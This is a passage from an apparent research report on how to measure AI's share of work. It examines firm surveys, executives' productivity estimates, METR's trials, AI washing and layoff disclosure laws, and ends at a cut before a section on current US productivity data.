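If one insurer with 910 employees uses AI and nine insurers with 10 employees each don't, adoption is 10% when every firm counts equally and 91% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The 91% figure would be the same if only one person at the large insurer had ever used the software.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Large firms were still well ahead in early October 2026, when about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine, according to Willison's averages of six consecutive surveys.

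About 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to Allen, which is higher than either figure. If both surveys were accurate and covered the same people, at least 9% of workers would have been using AI at firms that reported no use. Some of that gap is probably informal use that managers don't know about or don't count. But surveys of individuals can also include government employees, whom the business survey leaves out.

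Executives report far more AI adoption than the Census Bureau finds. In the four-country survey of executives that Goldschlag cites, 78% of US firms used AI, more than four times the Bureau's figure for about the same time. The survey's list of technologies included robots and autonomous vehicles, which explains part of the difference. But 54% of the firms used language models to generate text, still three times the Bureau's figure for AI of any kind.

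Goldschlag concludes that the respondent's job could explain only a modest part of the gap, based on Bonney and colleagues' comparison of answers from owners, executives and administrative staff. Senior executives may know about uses of AI that junior employees don't, but in a small firm the owner often fills in the Bureau's form. The kinds of firm that join each survey may matter more, though nobody has fully accounted for the difference.

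Payment records don't depend on who answers a survey. More than half of the card provider Ramp's business customers paid for AI in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But Ramp's customers aren't typical of US businesses, and a subscription doesn't show how much anyone uses the AI.

### How many tasks AI has taken over

The Census Bureau came closest to measuring an AI share in extra questions it asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Businesses that had used AI to do employees' tasks could say that it had taken over "a small number", "a moderate number" or "a large number" of those tasks.

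According to Goldschlag's summary, about 10% of AI-using firms had replaced tasks in this way, and 71% of those chose "a small number". Since 18% of all firms used AI, only about one US business in 200 reported that AI had taken over more than a small number of tasks. This figure is a much better guide to automation than the adoption rate, but it is not a proper AI share because the question gives no total to compare the replaced tasks with. Five tasks might be half the work of a small bookkeeping firm and almost none of the work of a bank.

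The Bureau also asked how AI had affected total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses saw no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6% had seen no change. AI adoption more than tripled between the two surveys, but businesses were no more likely to report an effect on jobs.

These percentages are shares of businesses, so they don't show how many jobs were added or cut. If 23 small firms each hire one person because of AI and 20 large firms each cut 100 jobs, more businesses report an increase than a decrease, but together they employ 1,977 fewer people. A business could also truthfully report no change after hiring fewer young people and more experienced ones, as payroll records suggest has happened in some jobs exposed to AI.

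### What almost 6,000 executives reported

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the four-country survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University. The organisers of the US and British surveys recruited executives by telephone and did not pay them, which reduces the risk of impostors answering for money.

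On average across the countries, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, though average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Over the previous three years, more than 90% had seen no effect on employment at their firm, and 89% had seen none on sales per employee.

The February version of the paper instead reports that "over 80%" of firms saw no impact on either employment or productivity. The two statements are compatible if the February figure counts only firms that saw no effect on either. If 90% of firms report no effect on employment and 89% report none on productivity, the share reporting no effect on either could be anywhere from 79% to 89%.

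The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |

The forecasts are consistent with each other, because productivity rises by roughly the growth in output plus the fall in employment. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. Across the four countries, employment would fall by about 1.75 million jobs by 2028. US employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

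A gain of 1.4% over three years is just under 0.5% a year. US executives expected 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. Even that would add usefully to normal US productivity growth of about 1.9% a year, but it would not be a sign of transformative AI.

Businesses have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. Late in 2025, just over 20% of US businesses expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. In 2023 they had been too optimistic, expecting the share to grow by more than 25% when it grew by only 14%. Predicting AI's effect over three years is much harder, because executives don't control how much the AI they buy will help. The executives who made three-year forecasts also did so before the large improvements in AI during 2026.

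### The gap in finance chiefs' answers

US chief financial officers (CFOs) and other finance executives were asked about productivity in two ways, and their answers don't match. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected the 734 responses for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through a regular survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median company had 118 employees, and nearly 60% had invested in AI in the previous year.

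The executives estimated how AI had affected outcomes including output per worker, revenue and total employment over the past 12 months. They chose from bands such as "little to no change" and "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", and the researchers converted each band into a number, such as 3% for an increase of 1 to 5%.

Baslandze and colleagues used executives' survey answers to measure AI's effect on productivity in two ways. The reported gain is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. The implied gain is AI's effect on revenue minus its effect on employment, so a company that credits AI with 2% more revenue and 1% fewer staff has an implied gain of 3%. For 2025, the average reported gain was 1.8% and the average implied gain was 0.6%. The executives' expectations for 2026 gave a reported gain of 3.0% and an implied gain of 1.8%.

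Ten hypothetical insurers could produce exactly the 2025 averages:

| Insurers | Output per worker | Revenue | Employment | Reported gain | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up 1–5% | Up 1–5% | No change | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | Up 1–5% | No change | No change | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | No change | No change | No change | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all ten** | | | | **1.8%** | **0.6%** |

The gap comes entirely from the four insurers that report higher productivity without more revenue or fewer staff. The actual survey answers were more uneven, with at least half of the companies reporting no gain and at least a tenth reporting gains in the two highest bands.

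The implied gain is based on executives' own estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment, not on company accounts, so the survey compares two sets of perceptions. The bands also distort small effects. An insurer with a 1% rise in output per worker and a 0.9% rise in revenue might choose "1 to 5%" for the first and "little to no change" for the second, turning a difference of 0.1 points into a gap of 3 points. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results with other ways of converting the bands, but no conversion can recover differences within a band.

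### Delayed revenue or overestimation?

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects gains that haven't reached revenue yet. One of the four insurers might be using the time AI saves to develop a new policy that won't bring in premiums until next year. Another might answer customers faster without charging more, an improvement in quality that doesn't show up in revenue.

The evidence for delay is that the reported gains for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026, both on average and in each of the four sectors studied. The companies with the largest implied gains also tended to be those that had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers, and new products take time to sell. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. If the executives overestimated what AI had done for output per worker, they may also have overestimated 2026 revenue.

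A third insurer might have a fixed number of claims and keep all its staff, so faster work would only give them more slack. The uplift would be real, but it would have no economic effect until the insurer found more work or employed fewer people.

The fourth insurer's staff may not be any faster. The executives have a good record of forecasting their companies' sales, prices and wages, but they can check those forecasts against the accounts every year. AI's effect on output per worker never appears in the accounts, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes in estimating it.

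The next survey could help separate these explanations. If revenue was delayed, executives looking back on 2026 should report an implied gain of about 1.8%. If they report about 0.6% again and forecast the larger gain for 2027 instead, overestimation or wasted time will look more likely.

### What METR's trials found

The best-known evidence of overestimation comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

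The programmers thus thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error would reduce the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff poll to about 2.7, though there is no reason to expect the same error with much better tools and different work.

A far smaller mistake could explain the CFOs' answers. Suppose an insurer's staff use AI for 6% of their working time and believe that it cuts the time for that work by 20%, when it saves nothing. If the executives believed what their staff told them, they would overestimate the saving by 1.2% of all working time, which is the whole gap between 1.8% and 0.6%.

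METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. METR thought these estimates probably understated the speedup, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Programmers who let agents run while they did something else also found it hard to record how long each task took.

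The original slowdown result is therefore out of date. It concerned early 2025 tools, and today's agents can often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their own work, so surveys of perceived uplift need checking against recorded output. Such checks are becoming harder to run because METR has had difficulty recruiting people to work without AI, though this reluctance suggests that programmers find the tools valuable.

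### Official data that would measure an AI share

Goldschlag's June 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, makes eleven proposals for better official data. Most would improve evidence about adoption or about AI's effect on jobs, and only a few could measure an AI share:

| Proposal | What it would measure | Would it give an AI share? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions every year | Adoption, effects on jobs and a rough count of tasks taken over | Nearly, if the Bureau added a total |
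| Add AI questions to the monthly household survey | How many workers use AI, for which tasks and how intensively | Yes, if workers estimated the share of their work |
| Ask employers how many hires and layoffs were due to AI | Economic effect, as employers perceive it | No |
| Link firms' answers about AI to employment records | Differences in hiring between firms that use AI and those that don't | No |
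| Add occupations to quarterly employment records | Which kinds of job are growing or shrinking | No |
| Standardise AI developers' data on how customers use their models | Which tasks people bring to AI | No, because the data omit work done without it |

The other proposals include tracking AI start-ups, linking university records to later employment and encouraging AI developers to share data with statistical agencies. Linking firms' answers to employment records would be especially valuable, because researchers would no longer have to use workers' occupations to guess which of them AI affects.

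The household survey is the most promising way to measure AI's share of work. The Pew Research Center already asks US workers how much of their work is "done with AI", with answers from "none" to "all". An official version could ask for a percentage of working hours and reach many more people. But workers would still be estimating, and an hour spent correcting AI's mistakes would count as work done with AI. Workers also may not notice AI inside ordinary software, and the survey would miss tasks that AI does without a worker.

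The Census Bureau also plans to ask businesses in its annual economic survey how much they spend on AI. Companies can check these figures against their accounts, but AI's share of total costs would badly understate its share of the work if AI was cheap. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) includes the percentage of staff who use AI. This is more informative than a yes or no answer, but it counts someone who uses AI once a week the same as someone who uses it all day.

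The Census Bureau is considering new questions about AI's economic effects for its fortnightly survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The Bureau could ask each business to name its main unit of work, such as a claim or an invoice, and to state what percentage of those units AI completed last month without an employee's help. As with an SEC disclosure rule, the answers wouldn't be comparable across industries. But the Bureau surveys the same businesses every twelve weeks, so it could see whether and how quickly the percentage was rising at each one.

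## Why firms overstate or hide their use of AI

The Census Bureau keeps a business's survey answers confidential, but investors, customers, staff and competitors can all read a figure the business publishes, and a number that pleases one group may alarm another. In economists' models, a company discloses its AI share if it expects to gain more from people's reactions than it loses by disclosing.

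### Why silence should unravel, and doesn't

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, every company's private information becomes known. Suppose 100 firms send the same number of letters to customers, and AI drafts 20% of the letters on average. Suppose also that investors prefer firms with a high AI share, can check any published figure for free, and know that each firm has measured its own share.

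| Number of firms | AI's share of each firm's letters | Does the firm speak if disclosure is free? | Does it speak if disclosure is costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | No, but its silence gives it away | No |
| 30 | 15% | Yes | No |
| 15 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 80% | Yes | Yes |

If all the firms stay silent, investors assume that each one is at the average of 20%. The 30 firms above that average then publish their figures to correct this. Investors work out that the remaining 70 firms average about 9%, so the firms at 15% publish too. Only the firms at 5% stay silent, so investors can infer their share. Economists call this unravelling.

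Disclosure stops early if publishing a figure harms the firm, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing helps competitors, and this hurts a firm as much as a 25-percentage-point drop in investors' estimate of its AI share. A firm at 50% still discloses, because that raises investors' estimate by 30 points. Once the top 15 firms have disclosed, investors estimate the AI share of the other 85 at about 13%. A firm at 30% could raise that estimate by only 17 points, so it doesn't disclose.

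The 15 published figures average 60%, three times the true average, although every firm has been honest. A forecaster who counted the firms that published nothing as zero would get 9%, less than half the true average.

Investors also more readily excuse a company's silence when they don't know whether it has measured anything, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. This probably applies to most companies today, since few have the software to count AI's share of their work.

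The ideal conditions also fail if investors can't check the figures. A firm where AI produces 15% of output can then claim 60%. Sensible investors therefore discount every claim, including the true ones, so an honest firm has less reason to measure its share carefully.

### What a company gains from a high figure

Investors have rewarded fashionable labels before. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) found in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* that shares of companies that changed to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999 gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much of their business was online. AI is unlikely to lift an established company's shares as much. Yu and colleagues found little sign that investors reward individual S&P 500 companies for adopting AI.

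A company that sells AI also has a reason to report a high figure because its own use of AI advertises its product. Goldman argues that such claims also encourage clients of the big technology companies to buy more AI, by suggesting they will otherwise risk falling behind. The company can choose the most impressive of several true figures. Pichai put AI's share of Google's code at over 30%, a better figure for selling AI than the productivity gain of about 10% that he estimated at the same time, based on the hours the company's engineers saved each week.

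Competitors' claims also push firms to overstate their use of AI. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, names competitive pressure as a cause of AI washing, or claiming more or better use of AI than a firm has. A high figure may also attract engineers who want to work with the newest tools. An occupational psychologist Goldman interviewed thought chief executives made such claims partly to warn their existing staff to perform better.

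Companies later back away from some of these claims. The payments company Klarna promoted AI's ability to replace workers, but in May 2025 its chief executive ended an AI-driven hiring freeze so that customers could always speak to a person. A company has much less reason to publicise such a retreat than the original success, so a collection of announcements will tend to miss decreases in AI use.

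Company filings are similarly upbeat. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-Ks, the notices that listed companies file within four business days of an important event. About two thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Companies often attach press releases to these notices, and press releases are upbeat about most subjects, so the finding is better evidence of selective disclosure in general than of a problem specific to AI.

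### When exaggeration becomes fraud

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. According to CFO Brew's *SEC cracks down on AI washing* (2024), Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the charges. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in AI models to choose investments, which the SEC found it had not done. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In another settlement that year, over claims of automated trading with AI, the SEC charged the adviser's chief executive and a board member as well as the business, according to Seward & Kissel (2024).

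Presto Automation came close to making a false claim about AI's share of its work. It sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders, and said that the system removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025, the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. It didn't fine Presto, partly because the company had cooperated and was in poor financial condition.

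Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

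The fines are small compared with what a company might gain. Delphia made misleading statements from August 2019 to August 2023, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*, so its penalty came to about $56,000 for each of those four years. Criminal charges and shareholder lawsuits are much stronger deterrents. Strauss and colleagues cite counts of 7 securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 up to October. The SEC still treated AI washing as an enforcement target in 2025, according to Donahue.

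These enforcement cases mostly concern AI that was absent or barely worked. A percentage with an undefined unit, like Anthropic's share of "contributions", is much harder to challenge, so enforcement does more to prevent firms from claiming AI they don't have than from counting AI's share generously.

Researchers can look for milder exaggeration by comparing what companies say with what they do, but the results so far are mixed. Schubert compared earnings calls with job advertisements, and the results were reassuring at the industry level. For the typical company, however, statements about AI were only weakly linked to specialist staff in Cao and colleagues' study and to investment in Kalyani and Li's.

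A company that fails such a test isn't necessarily exaggerating, because it may license its AI from another company. Patents are a particularly poor check because they show who invents AI, not who uses it.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Competitors can learn from a detailed disclosure. If an insurer announces that AI settles 70% of its motor claims but only 5% of its injury claims, its rivals learn where to invest without paying for the failed experiments. AI developers have the most to lose from such disclosures, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence about its own research.

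Firms may also hide their use of AI because customers may object to it. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff did. When it identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The experiment measured real purchases instead of opinions, but chatbots have improved and become familiar since then, so the effect may now be much smaller.

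More recent experiments have found smaller losses of trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people learned that someone had used AI for a task. Trust fell by about 16% when a professor had used it for grading, 18% when a company had used it in advertising and 20% when a graphic designer had used it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. A company therefore has reason to disclose its AI use if it expects to be found out, but to stay silent if it thinks discovery is unlikely.

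Employees may also overstate or hide their use of AI when they report to managers. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. If an insurer asks its staff how many letters they draft with AI, and some underreport because they fear looking lazy or replaceable, the insurer may in good faith publish a figure that is too low. This is less of a problem for code when editors and agents keep logs.

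Unions can use a company's disclosures against it in negotiations. Velazquez, a law professor and vice chair of the disclosure subcommittee behind the SEC committee's recommendation on AI, notes that US employers must already give unions information relevant to bargaining. He suggests that unions could demand the same facts about AI that investors receive. An insurer that told shareholders it was replacing clerks with AI would then find it hard to assure the clerks' union that their jobs were safe.

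New laws can make it expensive for firms to admit that AI replaced workers. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) describes a New York bill that would apply when AI or other automation was a substantial cause of job losses. Employers would owe affected workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay, or retraining. For an insurer that replaces 100 clerks who each earn $5,000 a month, three months' pay would cost $1.5 million. The insurer would owe nothing under the bill if it could attribute the cuts to falling demand. It would risk penalties of up to $10,000 a day if it lied, but layoffs often have several causes, which leaves room to dispute whether AI was a substantial one.

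### What Meta's targets count

A company can distort its own figures without meaning to mislead outsiders if it sets staff a target for using AI. Leaked documents show that Meta set such targets for its engineers. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* summarises the targets, and Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives dates for two of them.

| Who the target covered | Target | What it counts |
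|---|---|---|
| Central product organisations, fourth quarter of 2025 | 55% of code changes "agent-assisted" | Changes |
| Mid-level and senior engineers | 80% use AI tools | People |
| Creation organisation, first half of 2026 | 65% of engineers write more than 75% of their committed code with AI | People above a threshold |
| Scalable Machine Learning organisation, February 2026 | 50% to 80% of code AI-assisted | Code |

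These are goals, so they don't show what Meta's engineers achieved. Even if the engineers met them, AI's share of the code could be much lower than the target percentages. Suppose a team makes 20 changes of 100 lines each, and an agent writes five lines in 11 of them. The team would meet the 55% target for agent-assisted changes, but the agent would have written less than 3% of the lines.

The creation organisation's target is harder to meet through token use, but the overall share of code written with AI could still vary widely. If every engineer writes the same amount of code, 65% of them could write just over 75% of their code with AI while the others use none, for an overall share of about 49%, or the share could be close to 100%. Engineers count towards the target only if they cross the 75% threshold, so someone at 70% has a reason to find a few more uses for AI, while someone at 20%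 may not bother and someone at 90% has nothing to gain.

An engineer who has written 30 of 100 lines by hand and the rest with AI could ask an agent to rename the variables in ten of the handwritten lines. If the company's software then counts those ten lines as written with AI, the AI share rises from 70% to 80% without saving any work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Amazon employees began gaming an internal AI leaderboard. Google has in some cases made AI use part of performance reviews, according to Jacobs, so some of the rise in its AI share may reflect what managers reward.

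A senior engineering manager at Meta wrote of the machine learning team's goal, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Without metrics, the team would be less tempted to game the number, but Meta would also have no reliable way to know whether the team had reached its goal.

Meta also has reasons other than saving labour today to encourage AI use. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that the company asked thousands of engineers to use its own coding agent to help it improve its models. If engineers give the agent jobs they could have done faster themselves, AI's share of their output rises while the output itself falls.

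Targets mislead forecasters most when they are new. If a company starts rewarding AI use in January, its AI share may jump in the first quarter because staff change what they record or hand trivial work to agents. Growth after that is more informative if the target stays the same.

### What employers tell New York and what they announce

Layoffs can give firms a reason either to overstate or to hide their use of AI. A company that hired too many people or lost customers can impress investors by presenting job cuts as modernisation, while one that has replaced people with AI may prefer to give another reason. In early 2024 the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make its largest-ever layoffs possible, but a spokesperson later denied that AI was replacing workers. Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024) calls this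 an "AI two-step", in which companies promise efficiency to investors but avoid linking AI to lost jobs.

New York tested whether employers would admit that AI contributed to layoffs. US employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under federal and state laws known as WARN Acts. Since March 2025, New York's form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, which technology was responsible. In almost a year, 162 employers filed over 750 notices covering just under 28,300 workers, and not one of the notices cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI*.

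In public, however, US employers blamed AI for 54,694 layoffs in the first eleven months of 2025, about 5% of all the layoffs they announced. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports this count, which comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The same share of the workers in New York's notices would be about 1,300 people.

The contrast suggests that employers are less willing to blame AI on a government form than in an announcement, but there are other possible explanations. A few large employers account for many of the announced cuts and may have made them outside New York. The form is also vague. The National Law Review points out that New York didn't amend the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer the question, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the main cause.

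Announced job cuts attributed to AI rose to 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. This was 2.6 times the number a year earlier, while AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled. The rise in share exaggerates the change because total cuts fell 41%, to 692,510, from a year in which government layoffs were unusually high (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

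Monthly counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI are too erratic to track AI's progress. Employers blamed AI for about 8,700 cuts from August through October, then for 20,992 in November alone, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Large companies announce layoffs in big batches, and a plan that takes years to carry out can enter the count in a single month. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

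A change in which kinds of companies blame AI for job cuts may be more informative. In November, they included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record. Insurers don't usually sell AI, so they have less to gain from advertising it, although they may still want to impress investors. Even so, the year's AI-attributed cuts were only about 0.1% of US jobs.

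Better layoff reports would still miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave. The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature has passed, would cover them. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year how many people AI had displaced and how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI. The governor had not signed the bill by late August.

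Other states have gone further with layoff notices. Connecticut's new disclosure requirements took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish quarterly totals of jobs lost to technology.

Congress has not yet passed a national rule. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, and the public would see the results. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, according to Giella, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. In early December it was still a bill. Another Senate proposal, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor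 in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

### Which way the figures lean

Companies that sell AI probably overstate its share of their ordinary work, mostly by choosing generous counting rules. The leading developers may be less open about how much they have automated AI research, because details could help rivals or invite regulation. For example, Anthropic publicly described an acceleration as "less than two" when METR calculated it at 1.97 from one indicator. A forecaster therefore has reason to doubt a developer's code percentage, but shouldn't take that as evidence that its research is moving more slowly than it says.

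Other listed companies probably tend to overstate their use of AI to investors and understate it to workers or regulators. When the same company makes both kinds of statement, the difference between them roughly indicates how much its audience affects what it says. Private companies have no public shareholders to impress and seldom have to publish anything, so outsiders will tend to underestimate how much they use AI. Start-ups that need funding are an exception, as the allegations about Nate suggest.

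A constant bias would do little to distort a trend. If an insurer always reports one and a half times its true AI share, a rise from 20% to 40% appears as 30% to 60%, and the reader correctly concludes that the share has doubled. This inference fails once the inflated figure approaches 100%, or if the insurer exaggerates more over time.

Selection is harder to correct, because it can reverse the apparent trend even when every company is honest. Suppose the 15 firms at 30% in the earlier example raise their AI share to 45%, while the other 85 stay the same. The true average rises from 20% to about 22%. The 15 firms now benefit enough from publishing their shares to do so, and because those shares are lower than the ones already published, the published average falls from 60% to 52.5%. The number of firms that publish a figure doubles, which greatly exaggerates the true change.

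Following the same firms over time avoids that error, but it would miss firms that start reporting later, and it works only while the original firms keep reporting. Firms with the highest AI shares might be the first to stop if public anger or the legal cost of admitting job losses increased. If the five firms at 80% in the original example stopped reporting, the published average would fall from 60% to 50% even though AI was doing as much work as before.

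## Do these figures move before the economy does?

Even honest and complete company figures would help forecasters only if they moved well before the economy, gave few false alarms, and looked different when transformative AI is a few years away than when it isn't. Researchers can check timing and false alarms against past technologies, as with the AI hiring boom of the 2010s, but they can't check the third condition this way because transformative AI has never arrived.

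*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes how a technology with many uses usually affects the economy. The technology becomes more capable and its costs fall, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and national productivity and employment change last. Most company figures concern investment and adoption, so they should move before productivity statistics if AI follows this order.

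### Managers' outlook and economic growth

The best evidence that company statements can shift before the economy does comes from managers' expectations for the economy, not their statements about AI. In *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to analyse more than 120,000 earnings call transcripts from 2006 to 2023. They call the resulting measure the AI Economy Score because they used AI to analyse the transcripts.

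They split each transcript into sections of up to 2,500 words. For each section, they asked the model how the company's optimism about the US economy would change over the next quarter. The model chose one of five answers, scored from −1 ("decrease substantially") to 1 ("increase substantially") in steps of 0.5. A section with no relevant information scored 0. They averaged the section scores for each call, then averaged across companies to get the national score for each quarter.

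A one-standard-deviation rise in the score (0.022) was associated with GDP growth about 1.4 percentage points higher. A model based on interest rates, credit spreads and past growth explained 45% of the variation in GDP growth, and adding the score raised this to 49%. The score also predicted next-quarter growth better than a long-running survey of professional forecasters.

The paper's abstract gives a horizon of up to 10 quarters, but that applies to employment. The horizon for GDP is much shorter unless the score draws on more questions:

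| What the score predicts | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| GDP | 4 quarters |
| Industrial production | About 7 quarters |
| Wages | About 8 quarters |
| Employment | 10 quarters |
| GDP, using answers to 14 questions | 14 quarters |

The 14 questions cover subjects such as revenue, wages and investment. The combined score gives more weight to answers that predicted companies' sales in earlier quarters. Its long forecast horizon deserves caution because the 72 quarters of data contain only two recessions and about five separate 14-quarter periods.

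ChatGPT's training data ran to September 2021, so its scores may also reflect events that happened after the calls. Jha and colleagues tested this by removing names and dates from a sample of transcripts, then discarding the 35% in which another model could still identify the company. The score still predicted the next quarter's growth. Calls held after the training data ended covered too few quarters to test forecasts of GDP, but managers' outlook for their own company in those calls did predict its sales.

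### Why this success may not carry over

Managers can forecast an ordinary downturn partly because they see falling orders before statisticians do. They also help cause it, because growth slows when thousands of companies expect weak demand and cut investment. Managers at an insurer, for example, have neither advantage in forecasting transformative AI. They don't know what an AI developer's next model will be able to do, and optimism about AI may lead them to buy it, but that won't make it work.

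The score missed the collapse of early 2020 because managers didn't foresee the pandemic. Most of them could be just as unprepared for a sudden advance at an AI developer.

An average across companies would also hide an acceleration at a few of them. The data include roughly 2,000 calls per quarter, so if five large technology companies moved from "no change" to "increase substantially", the national score would rise by only 0.0025. That is about a ninth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between quarters.

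The method could still be useful. Researchers could use a model to identify earnings calls that report gains companies have already made from AI, then test whether an increase in such calls in one industry precedes faster productivity growth there. These calls are rare so far, and the test would need several more years of data. It would show only whether the calls predict ordinary gains.

### Delays with electricity and computers

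Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the power station opened.

Much of the delay came from reorganising factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work.

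Computers took less time to show up in productivity growth, but still decades. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In the late 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Baslandze and colleagues compare that puzzle with AI today. US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

The length of the delay depends heavily on when the count starts. The San Francisco Fed (2026) counts nearly 70 years from AI's beginnings to ChatGPT, so a forecaster could argue that most of the wait is over. If the count starts at ChatGPT, a delay as long as the microprocessor's would last until the late 2040s. AI could spread faster because companies already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and because it can do some of the reorganisation itself. But neither electricity nor computers caused explosive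 growth, so their history is a better guide to when AI might bring ordinary gains than to whether it will be transformative.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained such delays in 2021 with the productivity J-curve. A company adopting a new technology has to train staff and redesign its work, and national accounts mostly don't count this effort as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the company benefits from this uncounted work.

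Suppose an insurer has 100 staff and produces $20 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign how it handles claims, and output falls to $18 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten people are building something valuable. Two years later they return to their old jobs and output reaches $24 million. Measured productivity is now a third higher than at its low point, but only 20% higher than before the project.

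The J-curve makes flat productivity weak evidence against an approaching boom, but it can also be used to explain away almost any disappointment. Years before language models were in wide use, Syverson was already describing technological history as one of lags (Axios, *There is no productivity crisis, experts say*, 2018). A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should decide in advance how long productivity can stay flat before that counts against the explanation.

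### What US productivity data show now

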